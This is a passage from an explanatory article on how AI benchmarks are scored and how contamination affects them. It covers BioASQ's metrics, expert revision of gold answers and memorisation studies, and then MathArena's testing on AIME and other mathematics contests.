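If the system ranks the correct name second on one question, first on another and nowhere on a third, its MRR is (1/2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.5. It would get the same MRR if it ranked the correct name second every time and never first. One question can change the score a lot because batches are small. The fourth batch of 2026 had only 11 factoid questions, so getting one more right could raise a system's MRR by 0.09.

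BioASQ scores list questions with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of returned names that are correct, and recall (R), the share of gold names that the system returned.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the gold answer has four names and a system returns five, three of them correct, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67.

For yes/no questions, BioASQ originally used the share of correct answers as its measure. But according to BioASQ's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the experts had written far more questions with the answer "yes" than "no", so a program could do well by always answering "yes". Since 2018 the official measure has been macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". Suppose 15 of 20 questions have the answer "yes". A program that always answers "yes" is right 75% of the time, but its F1 is 0.86 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so its macro-F1 is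 only 0.43.

The measure for articles in Phase A is mean average precision (MAP). It rewards systems for finding relevant articles and for putting them near the top of the list. For one question, the average precision is

AP = (sum of P(k) over every position k that holds a relevant article) / min(R, 10)

Here P(k) is the share of the first k articles that are relevant, and R is now the number of articles in the gold list. If a system returns two of three gold articles, in first and fourth place, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/3 = 0.5. MAP is the mean over all questions. From 2015 to 2019, BioASQ always divided by ten, so even a perfect list could score no more than 0.3 on a question with three gold articles. The change did not affect the ranking of the systems, but MAP scores from before and after 2020 are not comparable.

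For snippets, BioASQ calculates an F1 score from the number of characters that the returned and gold passages share.

Ideal answers need human graders, so the expert who wrote a question reads the answers to it and gives each one marks from 1 to 5 for including the necessary information, leaving out irrelevant information, avoiding repetition and being readable. Phases A+ and B had 560 submissions in 2026, each for a batch of 60 or 80 questions. If all of them included a full set of ideal answers, the experts had at least 33,000 paragraphs to grade.

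### Experts revise the gold answers

The first scores are preliminary. After the deadline, the experts review the articles, snippets and answers the systems returned and add any correct ones they had missed to the gold set. The official results use this larger set.

In the cystic fibrosis example, another system might answer ABCC7, a less common name for CFTR. If the expert had not listed that synonym, the system would score 0 at first. Once the expert added it, the score would become 1.

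Expert review can greatly change the lists of gold articles. The 340 test questions in 2025 had about 2.9 gold articles each before the experts had finished their review (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of BioASQ Tasks 13b and Synergy13 in CLEF2025*). The training set that year had 5,389 older questions with an average of 9.74 articles. A year later it also included the 340 test questions, and the average had risen to 10.74. Unless the experts also added articles to the older questions, the 340 questions must have ended up with about 27 articles each. The preliminary lists would then have contained only about a tenth of the articles the experts eventually accepted, so a system could lose many points for returning relevant articles. The scores in the 2026 overview are also preliminary. Exact answers probably change much less, at least for factoid questions, which have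 only one correct answer.

Only systems that take part in the competition benefit from this review. When a researcher runs an old BioASQ test on a newer model, no expert checks the output, and a correct answer that is missing from the gold set counts as wrong. The gold answers also go out of date. A list of drugs that was complete in 2016 may lack several that have appeared since, and a model that names them loses precision. Both problems lower scores on old tests, while contamination tends to raise them.

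### How a test becomes training data

After the review, BioASQ adds the questions and gold answers to a public training set for the next year's entrants, so each test is new only in the year it runs. The training set grew from 310 questions in 2014 to 5,389 in 2025. The 340 test questions from 2025 brought it to 5,729 for 2026, and the 280 from 2026 will bring it to 6,009.

A damaging leak is possible even before the gold answers are public. The experts' snippets come out one day after the questions, and training on both would help a model almost as much as training on the gold answers.

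BioASQ requires people to register before they can download the training set, which probably keeps web crawlers away from the original file but doesn't stop the questions from spreading. The licence allows anyone to republish the data with credit, and Krithara and colleagues have put a version with 4,721 questions on Zenodo, an open repository for research data.

The training set shows entrants what a good answer looks like, but it may also teach their systems habits that help only on BioASQ. Spiesberger and colleagues found this kind of effect in MuSR, where training on half of the test also raised scores on the other half. BioASQ entrants can train on thousands of old questions of the same four types as the new ones, some written by the same experts.

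In the 2026 competition, new experts, whose questions were not in the training set, wrote 64% of the test. Nentidis and colleagues suggest that this could be why the systems did worse at finding articles than in 2025. If so, part of the earlier success came from having learned how particular experts choose their articles. But this is weak evidence, because the comparison uses preliminary gold lists, which depend heavily on how thoroughly each expert searched.

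### Task a: predicting what indexers would decide

BioASQ has also run two tasks in which the gold answers did not yet exist when the systems responded. The older one is Task a. The US National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed, labels articles with terms from a fixed vocabulary called Medical Subject Headings. Human indexers used to choose about 13 headings per article, and new articles often went unlabeled for weeks.

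Every week, BioASQ released the titles and abstracts of articles that nobody had indexed yet, and entrants had 21 hours to predict the subject headings the library's indexers would assign. BioASQ scored the predictions as the indexers worked through the articles. According to Tsatsaronis and colleagues, about 10% of new articles had headings within two weeks and more than half within 12 weeks, so for the first competition BioASQ selected journals whose articles usually received headings within 90 days. The design was cheap because the library's staff produced the gold answers as part of their normal work.

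In 2019 the organisers noticed that the headings for a few test articles had appeared in PubMed earlier than expected. They found that the library published new headings at around 08:30 GMT, while entrants could still submit predictions, so from 2020 BioASQ closed submissions at 07:00.

Automation probably ended the task. The library had its own program for suggesting headings, which it improved with ideas from the winners of the first Task a. In 2018 the library began to index some articles without human involvement, and BioASQ stopped counting them. In 2021 the library announced that it would index all articles this way by mid-2022, which would leave no regular supply of human decisions to predict. The last training set for Task a dates from 2022. BioASQ explains the ending more positively, saying that the task "has fulfilled its goal" of advancing research on indexing.

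### Synergy: questions that are still open

The second such task, Synergy, began in 2021 with questions about COVID-19 and now covers any developing topic in biomedicine. Experts ask questions without knowing whether anyone can answer them yet. The 2026 task had four rounds, two weeks apart, and entrants had 72 hours to respond in each. According to BioASQ's *Task Synergy* page, each round uses the version of PubMed from a set date, so later rounds include newer articles.

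In the first round, systems return only articles and snippets. The experts mark which of these are relevant, and they mark a question as ready once they judge that there is enough evidence to answer it. Systems may then answer it in the next round. The experts choose the gold answers from what the systems submit, rather than writing their own as in Task b.

None of the 63 new questions for 2026 was ready in round one. The organisers then added three open questions from earlier years, and 42 of the 66 were ready in round two. The experts closed some questions as the rounds went on, and 55 of 64 were ready in round three and 47 of 48 in round four. Overall, the systems found enough material to answer 61 of the 63 new questions. For 48 of the 66, at least one system wrote an ideal answer that the expert considered good enough to serve as a gold answer.

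The zero in round one follows from the rules, which do not allow answers before round two. Many questions became ready after a single round of searching, so much of the evidence was probably already in PubMed when the experts asked them. The relevant facts may therefore have been in a model's training data, but the gold answers could not have been, because they did not exist yet.

A high score in round three or four may come partly from copying, because entrants receive the experts' verdicts between rounds, including the gold answers chosen so far. Articles and snippets the experts have already judged do not count again, but entrants may resubmit answers the experts have already approved. The cleanest result for any question is from the first round in which it is ready, before the experts have approved an answer.

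Synergy is also a lot of work for the experts, who judge new material every two weeks. Four experts did this for 74 questions in 2025. Synergy attracts far fewer teams than Task b, with seven entering in 2026.

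## How language models have scored on BioASQ and whether they had seen the answers

In *Is ChatGPT a Biomedical Expert?*, Ateia and Kruschwitz (2023) entered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in BioASQ's 2023 question-answering task. They gave the models each question, a description of the answer format and the experts' snippets, but no worked examples or extra training. In separate entries they left out the snippets, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

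Scores in the third and fourth batches of 2023, for which all four entries exist:

| Entry | Yes/no (macro-F1) | Factoid (MRR) | List (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best competitor | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.521 / 0.732 | 0.605 / 0.744 |
| GPT-4 with snippets | 0.906 / 0.918 | 0.481 / 0.565 | 0.574 / 0.719 |
| GPT-3.5 with snippets | 0.855 / 0.905 | 0.500 / 0.645 | 0.510 / 0.620 |
| GPT-4 without snippets | 0.863 / 0.775 | 0.365 / 0.237 | 0.231 / 0.413 |
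| GPT-3.5 without snippets | 0.758 / 0.417 | 0.308 / 0.274 | 0.233 / 0.347 |

When given the snippets, the models did well for systems without any adaptation to the task. They took the first two places on factoid questions in the first batch, and GPT-3.5 came first on list questions in the second batch. On yes/no questions, GPT-4 never finished higher than seventh.

Leaving out the snippets usually hurt factoid and list answers more than yes/no answers. In the first batch, GPT-4 got 22 of 24 yes/no questions right with or without them, while its factoid score dropped from 0.58 to 0.24 without them. A model with partial knowledge is more likely to guess a yes/no answer correctly than the name of a gene. GPT-3.5 did badly even on yes/no questions in the fourth batch, getting six of 14 right. Both models existed before BioASQ released the questions, so unless OpenAI updated them during the competition,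 their answers without snippets came from prior knowledge.

A year later, Ateia and Kruschwitz (2024), in *Can Open-Source LLMs Compete with Commercial Models?*, added Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral 8x7B, which anyone can download. Mixtral produced nothing usable without examples but was competitive with ten in the prompt. Fine-tuning did not measurably improve its results. The examples probably helped mostly by showing Mixtral how to lay out an answer.

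In *Can Language Models Critique Themselves?*, Ateia and Kruschwitz (2025) tested a dozen models on the last batch of the 2024 test before entering the 2025 competition. By then the questions and gold answers were public, so some of the newer models might have been trained on them. This could have led the researchers to pick the wrong model, but it could not have inflated their official results, which came from new questions.

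The small size of that batch was probably a bigger problem. It had 27 yes/no questions, and four of the models appear to have missed just one each. The researchers chose Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, partly because it was fast and cheap. In the 2025 competition, it answered all 17 yes/no questions correctly in the first Phase B batch and 14 of 17 in the next, two weeks later.

### The best scores in 2026

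Nentidis and colleagues report the best score in each batch of 2026. Entrants had the experts' snippets in Phase B but had to find their own in Phase A+.

| Batch | Yes/no questions | Yes/no, B | Yes/no, A+ | Factoid, B | Factoid, A+ | List, B | List, A+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.522 | 0.478 | 0.361 | 0.234 |
| 2 | 21 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.472 | 0.391 |
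| 3 | 11 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.588 | 0.529 | 0.518 | 0.326 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.576 | 0.409 | 0.654 | 0.484 |

A perfect score on so few questions proves little. If p is a system's true accuracy, meaning the share of questions it would get right if the experts could write an unlimited number of similar ones, its chance of getting n questions right in a row is pⁿ. For the 11 yes/no questions in the third batch, this chance is 5% when p is 0.76. At the 95% confidence level, 11 right out of 11 is therefore compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 76%, or almost one wrong answer in four. For the 21 questions in the second batch, the lower limit is 87%.

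The table also shows the best of many attempts. Entrants made 319 submissions in Phase B, about 80 per batch. A system with a true accuracy of 90% has a 31% chance of a perfect score on 11 questions, so if many of the 80 were that good, some would score perfectly by luck.

Following one system through all four batches gives a better estimate. *From Voting to Agent Collaboration* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korea University entry that put each yes/no question to four models from OpenAI and Google. Each model answered four times, with the snippets in a different order each time. If all the answers agreed, the system submitted that answer. Otherwise, further model calls sorted the evidence for and against and decided. The team's best version got 60 of the 65 questions right (92%), with at least one mistake in every batch.

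Yes/no questions are saturated, meaning the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. BioASQ's *Task 13b* results page for 2025 lists 72 entries for the first Phase B batch, and 22 of them have a perfect yes/no score. One of the 22 appears from its name to have used a small Mistral model with seven billion parameters. It scored only 0.35 on factoid questions, where the best score was 0.58.

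The perfect scores of 2026 are also preliminary. In the preliminary results for the second batch of 2025, one of Ateia and Kruschwitz's entries had a perfect yes/no score in Phase B. On the current results page, which includes the experts' marks for ideal answers, no entry has one. The best entries got 16 of 17 questions right, and their scores imply that each answered "yes" to a question whose gold answer is "no". The experts most likely changed one gold answer during their review.

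Factoid and list questions still leave room for improvement. Roh and colleagues' system, which had the best factoid score in the fourth batch of 2026, put the right name first on five of the 11 questions and lower in its list on another three. Some apparent mistakes may be correct names that are missing from the gold answers. For this reason, *Overview of BioASQ 2025* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's preliminary factoid and list scores as too low. But the later changes to the scores of Ateia and Kruschwitz's entries were small. One factoid score rose from 0.593 to 0.611 and one list score from 0.507 to 0.533, while another list score fell from 0.519 to 0.479.

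In Phase A+, the best yes/no systems missed one question in the second batch and one in the fourth, so they hardly needed the experts' snippets. The best list scores were 17% to 37% lower than in Phase B. List questions require several names, and a system that has not found the right articles will probably miss some.

For ideal answers, most entries in the first batch of 2025 averaged more than 4 out of 5 on all four of the experts' criteria. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest mark for including the necessary information, 4.58.

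Scores from different years are a poor measure of progress. The best Phase B factoid scores averaged 0.61 over the four batches of 2023 and 0.52 in 2026, and the best list scores fell from 0.62 to 0.50. Models improved greatly over those three years, so the scores probably fell because the questions were harder or the gold answers less complete. Comparing old and new systems on the same questions is more informative. The organisers still run OAQA, which won earlier editions of BioASQ, as a baseline. In the first batch of 2025, it scored 0.22 on factoid questions and 0.19 on list questions, while the best entries scored 0.58 and 0.55.

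### Testing models on damaged evidence

Systems that answer yes/no questions almost as well without the experts' snippets could be doing so for several reasons. The wording of a question might give the answer away, the model might have memorised the question, or it might simply know the biology. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to tell these apart by damaging or deleting the text a model is supposed to rely on. They measured the share of its above-chance performance that a model kept:

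R = 100 × (s − c) / (s₀ − c)

Here s₀ is the score with the text intact, s is the score with the damaged text, and c is the score expected from guessing. R is 100 if the model's score doesn't change and 0 if it falls to the level of guessing.

Most of the study concerns tests of natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On MNLI, a widely copied test released in 2018, the systems that answer without first reasoning kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance when the researchers deleted every noun, although people find many of the altered items difficult or impossible. On ANLI, a test whose writers tried to fool strong models, the same systems kept only 14% to 29%.

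A model might do this well on damaged items because it has memorized the originals. To check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pre-training corpus of OLMo 2 for 13-word sequences from the tests. They found 21% of MNLI's premises and more than 70% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI, which took its passages from Wikipedia. Long hypotheses from either test rarely appeared. So the corpus contained much of ANLI's source text but few of the test items, and models handled damaged items worse on ANLI than on MNLI.

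Having seen the premise did not help the models either. The researchers compared items with and without a premise in the corpus 80 times, across four models, four test sets and five kinds of damage. Seven of the comparisons showed a clear difference, and these went in both directions.

Their strongest evidence comes from 368 new items. The premises are sentences that people added to Wikipedia after September 1, 2026, too late for any of the eight language models in the study to have trained on them. Two other models wrote most of the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the labels. In 168 items, the hypotheses follow MNLI's style, in which a word such as "not" often signals a contradiction. Another 148 avoid the best-known signals of this kind. When the researchers deleted the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37%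 to 57%). When they instead deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which also removes "not", all seven models tested did worse on the MNLI-style items than on the others.

The models were therefore using shortcuts, meaning patterns in the wording that point to the right answer. New questions do not prevent this, because a model that has learned the patterns will still benefit if the writers keep giving answers away in the same way.

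### BioASQ questions without their snippets

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the same kind of experiment on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, 1,271 from the 2023 training set and 248 from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 tests. They damaged or removed the snippets but left the questions intact.

They scored the answers with AUC, which here is the chance that a model gives "yes" a higher score on a random question with the gold answer "yes" than on a random one with the gold answer "no". Accuracy would have been misleading because nearly all the models defaulted to "yes" more often as the evidence got worse, and "yes" is the right answer to most BioASQ questions. These models still got 97% to 100% of the "yes" questions right and made almost all their new mistakes on the "no" questions. Only Qwen3.8 got worse on both kinds.

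Share of above-chance AUC kept, in per cent, according to Talman and Chatzikyriakidis:

| Model | BioASQ: no evidence | BioASQ: no nouns | BioASQ: only nouns and verbs | MNLI: no evidence | MNLI: no nouns | MNLI: only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 98 | 92 | 27 | 60 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88 | 98 | 96 | 29 | 55 | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83 | 97 | 95 | 26 | 72 | 44 |
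| OLMo 3 32B | 77 | 94 | 89 | 51 | 79 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64 | 88 | 83 | 41 | 78 | 43 |

Without snippets, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on BioASQ, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI when they saw only the hypothesis. GPT-4o's AUC on BioASQ fell by only about five points. For example, if AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the percentage of above-chance performance kept is R = 100 × (0.90 − 0.5)/(0.95 − 0.5) = 89.

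The scores with damaged snippets look impressive partly because the models did so well without any snippets. OLMo 3 32B kept 89% of its intact-snippet score when the snippets contained only nouns and verbs, but it kept 77% with no snippets. Intact snippets therefore added 23 points and damaged ones 12, about half as much. By this stricter measure, damaged snippets gave four of the five models 51% to 73% of the gain from intact ones, so the models do use the evidence. The estimate for GPT-4o is 23%, but it is very uncertain because even intact snippets improved its score so little.

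In Phase B, BioASQ gives entrants the experts' snippets so that they can answer from the literature, but a strong model can answer most of the yes/no questions without reading them. The yes/no score therefore measures how well a system reads only poorly, though it is a reasonable measure of how often the system is right about biomedicine.

### Prior knowledge or memorisation?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first checked whether the wording of BioASQ's yes/no questions could predict the answers. They trained a simple classifier on single words and word pairs from the questions, without the snippets. It answered 64.5% of the 248 newer questions correctly, slightly below the 64.9% from always choosing the more common answer. Within the older training set it did somewhat better than chance, with a macro-F1 of 0.61, so the older questions may contain weak patterns that did not carry over to the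 newer ones.

The researchers looked for memorisation by comparing questions from before and after the models' training cutoffs. A model that had memorised old questions would need the snippets less for those than for fresh ones. According to the developers' stated cutoffs, questions from 2024 onwards are fresh for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and those from 2025 onwards are fresh for OLMo 3. Llama 3.3 70B is a sixth model, which the researchers ran only on BioASQ. DeepSeek has published no usable cutoff for V4-Pro, but a third-party report puts it before the 2026 test. Qwen3.8 has no published cutoff.

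The researchers used factoid questions for this comparison because there were too few new yes/no questions each year. Without snippets, every model kept about the same share of its performance on newer questions as on the training set, within the margin of error. Prior knowledge would produce this result, since a model that knows which gene causes a disease can name it whether the expert asked in 2016 or 2026.

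The researchers also looked for source-text contamination. They divided 1,668 factoid questions according to whether most of their snippets shared a 13-word run with OLMo 2's pre-training corpus, allowing for the number of snippets per question. Removing the snippets lowered scores on both groups, and the size of the drop did not differ measurably between them for any model. The models' knowledge could still come from the medical literature. A fact in BioASQ will often appear in many articles, so a model can learn it without having seen the abstract that the expert chose.

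Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that biomedical knowledge most likely explains the results, since neither the wording nor memorisation seems to. The larger version of OLMo 3 did better without snippets than the smaller one, as expected if it has more biomedical knowledge, but larger models also tend to memorise more.

The evidence against memorisation is weaker than the evidence that models can answer without the snippets. The large effect comes from yes/no questions, while both memorisation checks use factoid questions. The samples of fresh questions are also small, with only 71 factoid questions for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A score of around 50% on 71 questions has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a modest advantage from memorisation could easily go unnoticed.

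Talman and Chatzikyriakidis mention other limits. Their corpus search finds only exact copies, and it covers OLMo 2's training data, not OLMo 3's. The other models' training data are private, so the OLMo corpus is only a stand-in for them. They used a single prompt for each task and tested only six models on BioASQ. They regard the lack of a link between exposure and performance as evidence that memorisation is not the main explanation, but not as proof that the models never saw the questions.

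Roh and colleagues' results also hint that newer models had not memorized the answers. Before the 2026 competition, they compared methods on the 2025 test, which was public by then. Newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could have trained on those questions, depending on their training cutoffs, but GPT-4o is too old to have done so. GPT-4o still did at least as well on yes/no and factoid questions, with a best factoid score of 0.56 against 0.55 for GPT-5.4 and 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 had the best list score, 0.56, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o. The models did not all use the same prompts, and the scores suggest that the comparison used just one batch, with 17 yes/no and 26 factoid questions. Even so, a model that remembered the gold answers should have scored much higher.

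Memorised gold answers cannot help with new questions in BioASQ's Synergy task. The best factoid scores in its 2026 rounds ranged from 0.39 to 0.55, similar to those in the main task. The best yes/no scores were 1.00, 0.77 and 0.89 in the three rounds with answers. These results are hard to interpret because the gold answers come from the entrants' own submissions and the whole task had only 15 yes/no and 14 factoid questions.

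### Why retrieval scores fell in 2026

Systems were worse at finding the experts' articles and snippets in 2026 than in 2025. In their 2026 overview, Nentidis and colleagues report that the average of the best document scores fell from 0.323 to 0.142, and the average of the best snippet scores from 0.244 to 0.095. They link the fall to the new experts who wrote 64% of the questions.

Scores did fall, but by much less than these figures imply. The overview gives 0.142 as the average top score, but its own table shows that this is the mean score of all systems, averaged over the batches. The top document scores average 0.241. The overview's figures for 2025 also don't match those in the 2025 overview.

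| Measure | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best document score (MAP), 2025 | 0.425 | 0.442 | 0.324 | 0.180 | 0.343 |
| Best document score (MAP), 2026 | 0.283 | 0.239 | 0.211 | 0.231 | 0.241 |
| Best snippet score (F1), 2025 | 0.120 | 0.179 | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.122 |
| Best snippet score (F1), 2026 | 0.091 | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.106 | 0.095 |

In a like-for-like comparison, the best document scores fell by 30%, from 0.343 to 0.241, and the best snippet scores fell by 22%. Based on the overview's figures, the falls would be 56% and 61%.

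The best document score varied more within 2025 than between the two years. It dropped from 0.442 in the second batch to 0.180 in the fourth, lower than in any 2026 batch. The organisers also linked that drop to new experts, who had written more of the fourth batch than of the earlier ones. If the organisers are right, the best scores were between 0.18 and 0.28 in batches with many new experts and between 0.32 and 0.44 in the other three.

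The preliminary gold lists were also longer in 2026, with 3.4 to 5.3 articles per question depending on the batch, compared with 2.7 to 3.2 in 2025. A longer list gives a system more chances to find something relevant, but the system also has to find more articles for full marks, so the change could have raised or lowered scores. Testing the organisers' explanation would require comparing the same systems on questions written by new and experienced experts within one batch.

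In 2025, the best document score fell by more than half within four weeks, even though every batch was new when entrants received it. The lower scores in 2026 therefore don't by themselves show that models had already seen the older questions.

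## The AIME and other yearly mathematics competitions

Students sit mathematics competitions every year, and their results give a rough idea of how hard each one was. With BioASQ, it is hard to know whether one year's test was more difficult than another's, because only computer systems answer the questions. Most competition answers are also either right or wrong, so no expert has to add missing synonyms afterwards.

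AI developers often report scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which the Mathematical Association of America holds each February. It has two versions a year, AIME I and AIME II, with 15 problems each. A student takes only one, but people who test language models usually use all 30 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it and a random guess is almost always wrong. According to Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), students qualify by finishing in the top 5% of an earlier exam, but the median score is only four to six out of 15. The AIME helps select students for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where they must write proofs.

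### Testing models within days of a contest

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, runs language models on contests like these soon after they take place (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). The team copies the problems from the official source, checks them for errors and has each model answer every problem four times. A program extracts and marks the final answers, a language model also marks them, and a person reviews any disagreement.

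For 2025, the team used four short-answer contests with 130 problems in total: the AIME, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), and contests at Brown and Carnegie Mellon universities. The team also used the USAMO and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for which human graders marked the proofs.

BioASQ entrants must answer before the organisers release the gold answers. MathArena usually starts testing models after the contest ends, when solutions may already be online. But the delay is a few days at most, and Balunovic and colleagues point out that developers need much longer than that to train on new data.

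The team continues to add models for months after a contest, and the leaderboard puts a warning sign next to any released after the contest date. The warning applies to many of the best-known results, since all 12 models in the paper's main table, including GPT-5 with 95.0%, came out after AIME 2025. The problems may still have been new to some of these models if their training cutoffs were before February 2025, but readers have to trust the cutoff dates that developers report.

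Results from models that existed before the contests don't require that trust. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 86.7% on AIME 2025 and 67.5% on HMMT 2025, while the top 1% of students scored 84.4% and 66.8%. DeepSeek-R1, also released in January, scored 70.0% and 41.7%, and the older GPT-4o scored 11.7% and 5.8%. Memorisation of the contest problems cannot explain o3-mini's results, so they are good evidence that such models had learned to solve new problems of this kind.

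Quick testing of new models leads to mistakes, most of which lower the scores. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from MathArena, lists several. The phrase "think step by step" in the prompt made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect on AIME 2026 but did badly on harder problems until the team switched on a setting that Anthropic had marked as outdated. MathArena now tries to reproduce a developer's own figures before publishing different ones.

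### AIME 2024 compared with AIME 2025

A model that has memorised an old contest should do better on it than on a new one of the same difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues had to write a new test, GSM1k, to match an old one. Balunovic and colleagues instead used students' results to adjust for the difference in difficulty between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

Suppose students at the 90th percentile solved 60% of the problems in 2024 and 53% in 2025. A model that solved 53% of the 2025 problems should then solve about 60% of the 2024 problems. Repeating this for every percentile gives a line that shows the expected 2024 score for each 2025 score. A model well above the line did better on the 2024 contest than its 2025 score would suggest.

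Many models were above the line, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, was about 40 points above it. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT. Balunovic and colleagues conclude that AIME 2024 was contaminated for most leading models and that HMMT was less affected because it is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

Their definition of contamination also includes tuning a model's settings or choosing between its versions based on AIME 2024 scores, which can raise those scores even without a leak.

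Students' results are also an imperfect guide to how difficult problems are for models. The models in the study averaged 69% accuracy in number theory, 65% in algebra, 56% in geometry and 49% in combinatorics (problems about counting and arrangements). A year with more combinatorics could therefore be harder for models without being harder for students. All the models answered the same 60 AIME problems, so if the 2024 problems happened to suit language models, most of the models would be above the line for that reason alone. QwQ-32B-Preview's result is stronger evidence because its gap was much larger than other models' gaps on the same problems.

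### Near-copies of new problems

Organisers check new contest problems for originality, but similar ones may still be online. Balunovic and colleagues looked for them with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web. They list similar problems for eight of the 30 in AIME 2025 and one of the 30 in HMMT 2025, including two that another researcher had reported. Six of the eight were on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and the others were on Quora and the tutoring site Wyzant.

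The first problem of AIME 2025 shows how close a match can be. It asks in which number bases above 9 the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. In base b, those numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and the Quora question asks when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. To solve it, rewrite the larger number:

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56

b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49. The AIME answer is their sum, 70. A model that remembered a solution to the Quora question would only have to recognise the same problem in different notation and add the two bases.

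Eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems had near-copies online, contrary to the assumption that new questions have none. Balunovic and colleagues think the effect on the results was small because most of these problems were easy, and a model that can already solve easy problems gains little from having seen them before. AIME problems get harder as the contest goes on, and none of the eight was among the last five in its version. For example, o3-mini scored 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. If it solved all eight that had near-copies, it solved 18 of the other 22, or 82%.

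The effect could be larger for weaker models, which are less likely to solve even the easy problems without help. There may also be more near-copies than were found, since a web search can miss a problem worded differently.

### Proofs from before and after the cutoff

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) compared old and new problems in a study of proof grading, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They collected 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025 and had three models write a proof for each: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Five people with experience of high-level competitions graded the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. For the 41% of proofs that more than one person graded, the grades were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

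All three models scored lower on problems released after their training cutoffs. Ma and colleagues suggest this may be because the models trained on the older problems, or because they are worse at problems unlike those they trained on.

The newer problems may also have been harder. The average grade was 3.09 for the Putnam, a contest for university students in the US and Canada, but only 1.26 for the tests that select the US team for the IMO. If the Putnam supplied half of the older problems but only a quarter of the newer ones, and the selection tests supplied the rest, the expected average would fall from 2.18 to 1.72 even if the models had memorised nothing.

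Such an imbalance is likely because the Putnam takes place in December and the study appeared in October 2025, so its 2025 problems could not include any from the Putnam. For a model with a cutoff in early 2025, the newer problems would all come from competitions on which models did worse. Comparing old and new problems within each competition would be fairer, and also adjusting for students' results would be better still, but dividing 145 problems by competition and date would leave few in each group.

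### How long a contest stays fresh

MathArena publishes the problems, answers and models' solutions for most of its contests, whereas the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize keeps its problems hidden from entrants. A MathArena contest therefore remains a fresh test only for models that finished training before its problems were published.

Alibaba released its Qwen2.5 models in September 2024, before the AIME of February 2025, so that contest is a fresh test for them. The versions of Qwen3 that many researchers now use came out in July 2025, five months after the contest, and may have trained on its problems. Researchers often train these models further to test new methods, and some have switched to the contests of February 2026 for evaluation.

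Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seirênes*. Their method trains a model to write misleading hints for mathematics problems and to solve the problems despite the hints. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy before and after this training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2 → 22.8 | 5.5 → 15.4 | 5.3 → 17.8 | 2.7 → 8.5 |
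| Qwen3-4B | 61.5 → 74.3 | 48.8 → 64.9 | 56.8 → 70.8 | 31.9 → 39.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 → 81.8 | 60.6 → 74.1 | 75.1 → 79.7 | 41.0 → 49.0 |

The models also improved by 5 to 14 points on the 2026 contests. Those contests took place after the original models' training cutoffs, so the improvement is unlikely to come from remembering the problems.

Before the extra training, Qwen3-30B scored 14 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, but it did as well on AIME 2026, which it cannot have seen, as on AIME 2024. For this model at least, the gap between 2024 and 2025 was probably due to harder problems in 2025 rather than contamination of the 2024 contest. This does not refute MathArena's finding, because comparing models with students would correct for the difference in difficulty if students also found 2025 harder. Without such a correction, a drop from one year to the next is weak evidence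 of contamination.

Other researchers still use older contests. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *USA*, trained small Qwen3 models and tested them on AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2026. Their main results average the two, and only the appendix separates the fresh contest from the one the models may have seen. In October, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) used AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025 in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*.

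Contamination matters less in studies like these than in a ranking of different companies' models, because training methods applied to the same model all start with the same memorised material. But Kocyigit and Yildirim found that further training can restore an advantage from leaked questions that had seemed lost. A method could therefore look better on an old contest because it revives more of what the model had memorised.

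### How much 30 problems can show

A score on 30 problems is a rough measure of how well a model would do on similar ones. If p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of problems, the standard error of the score is

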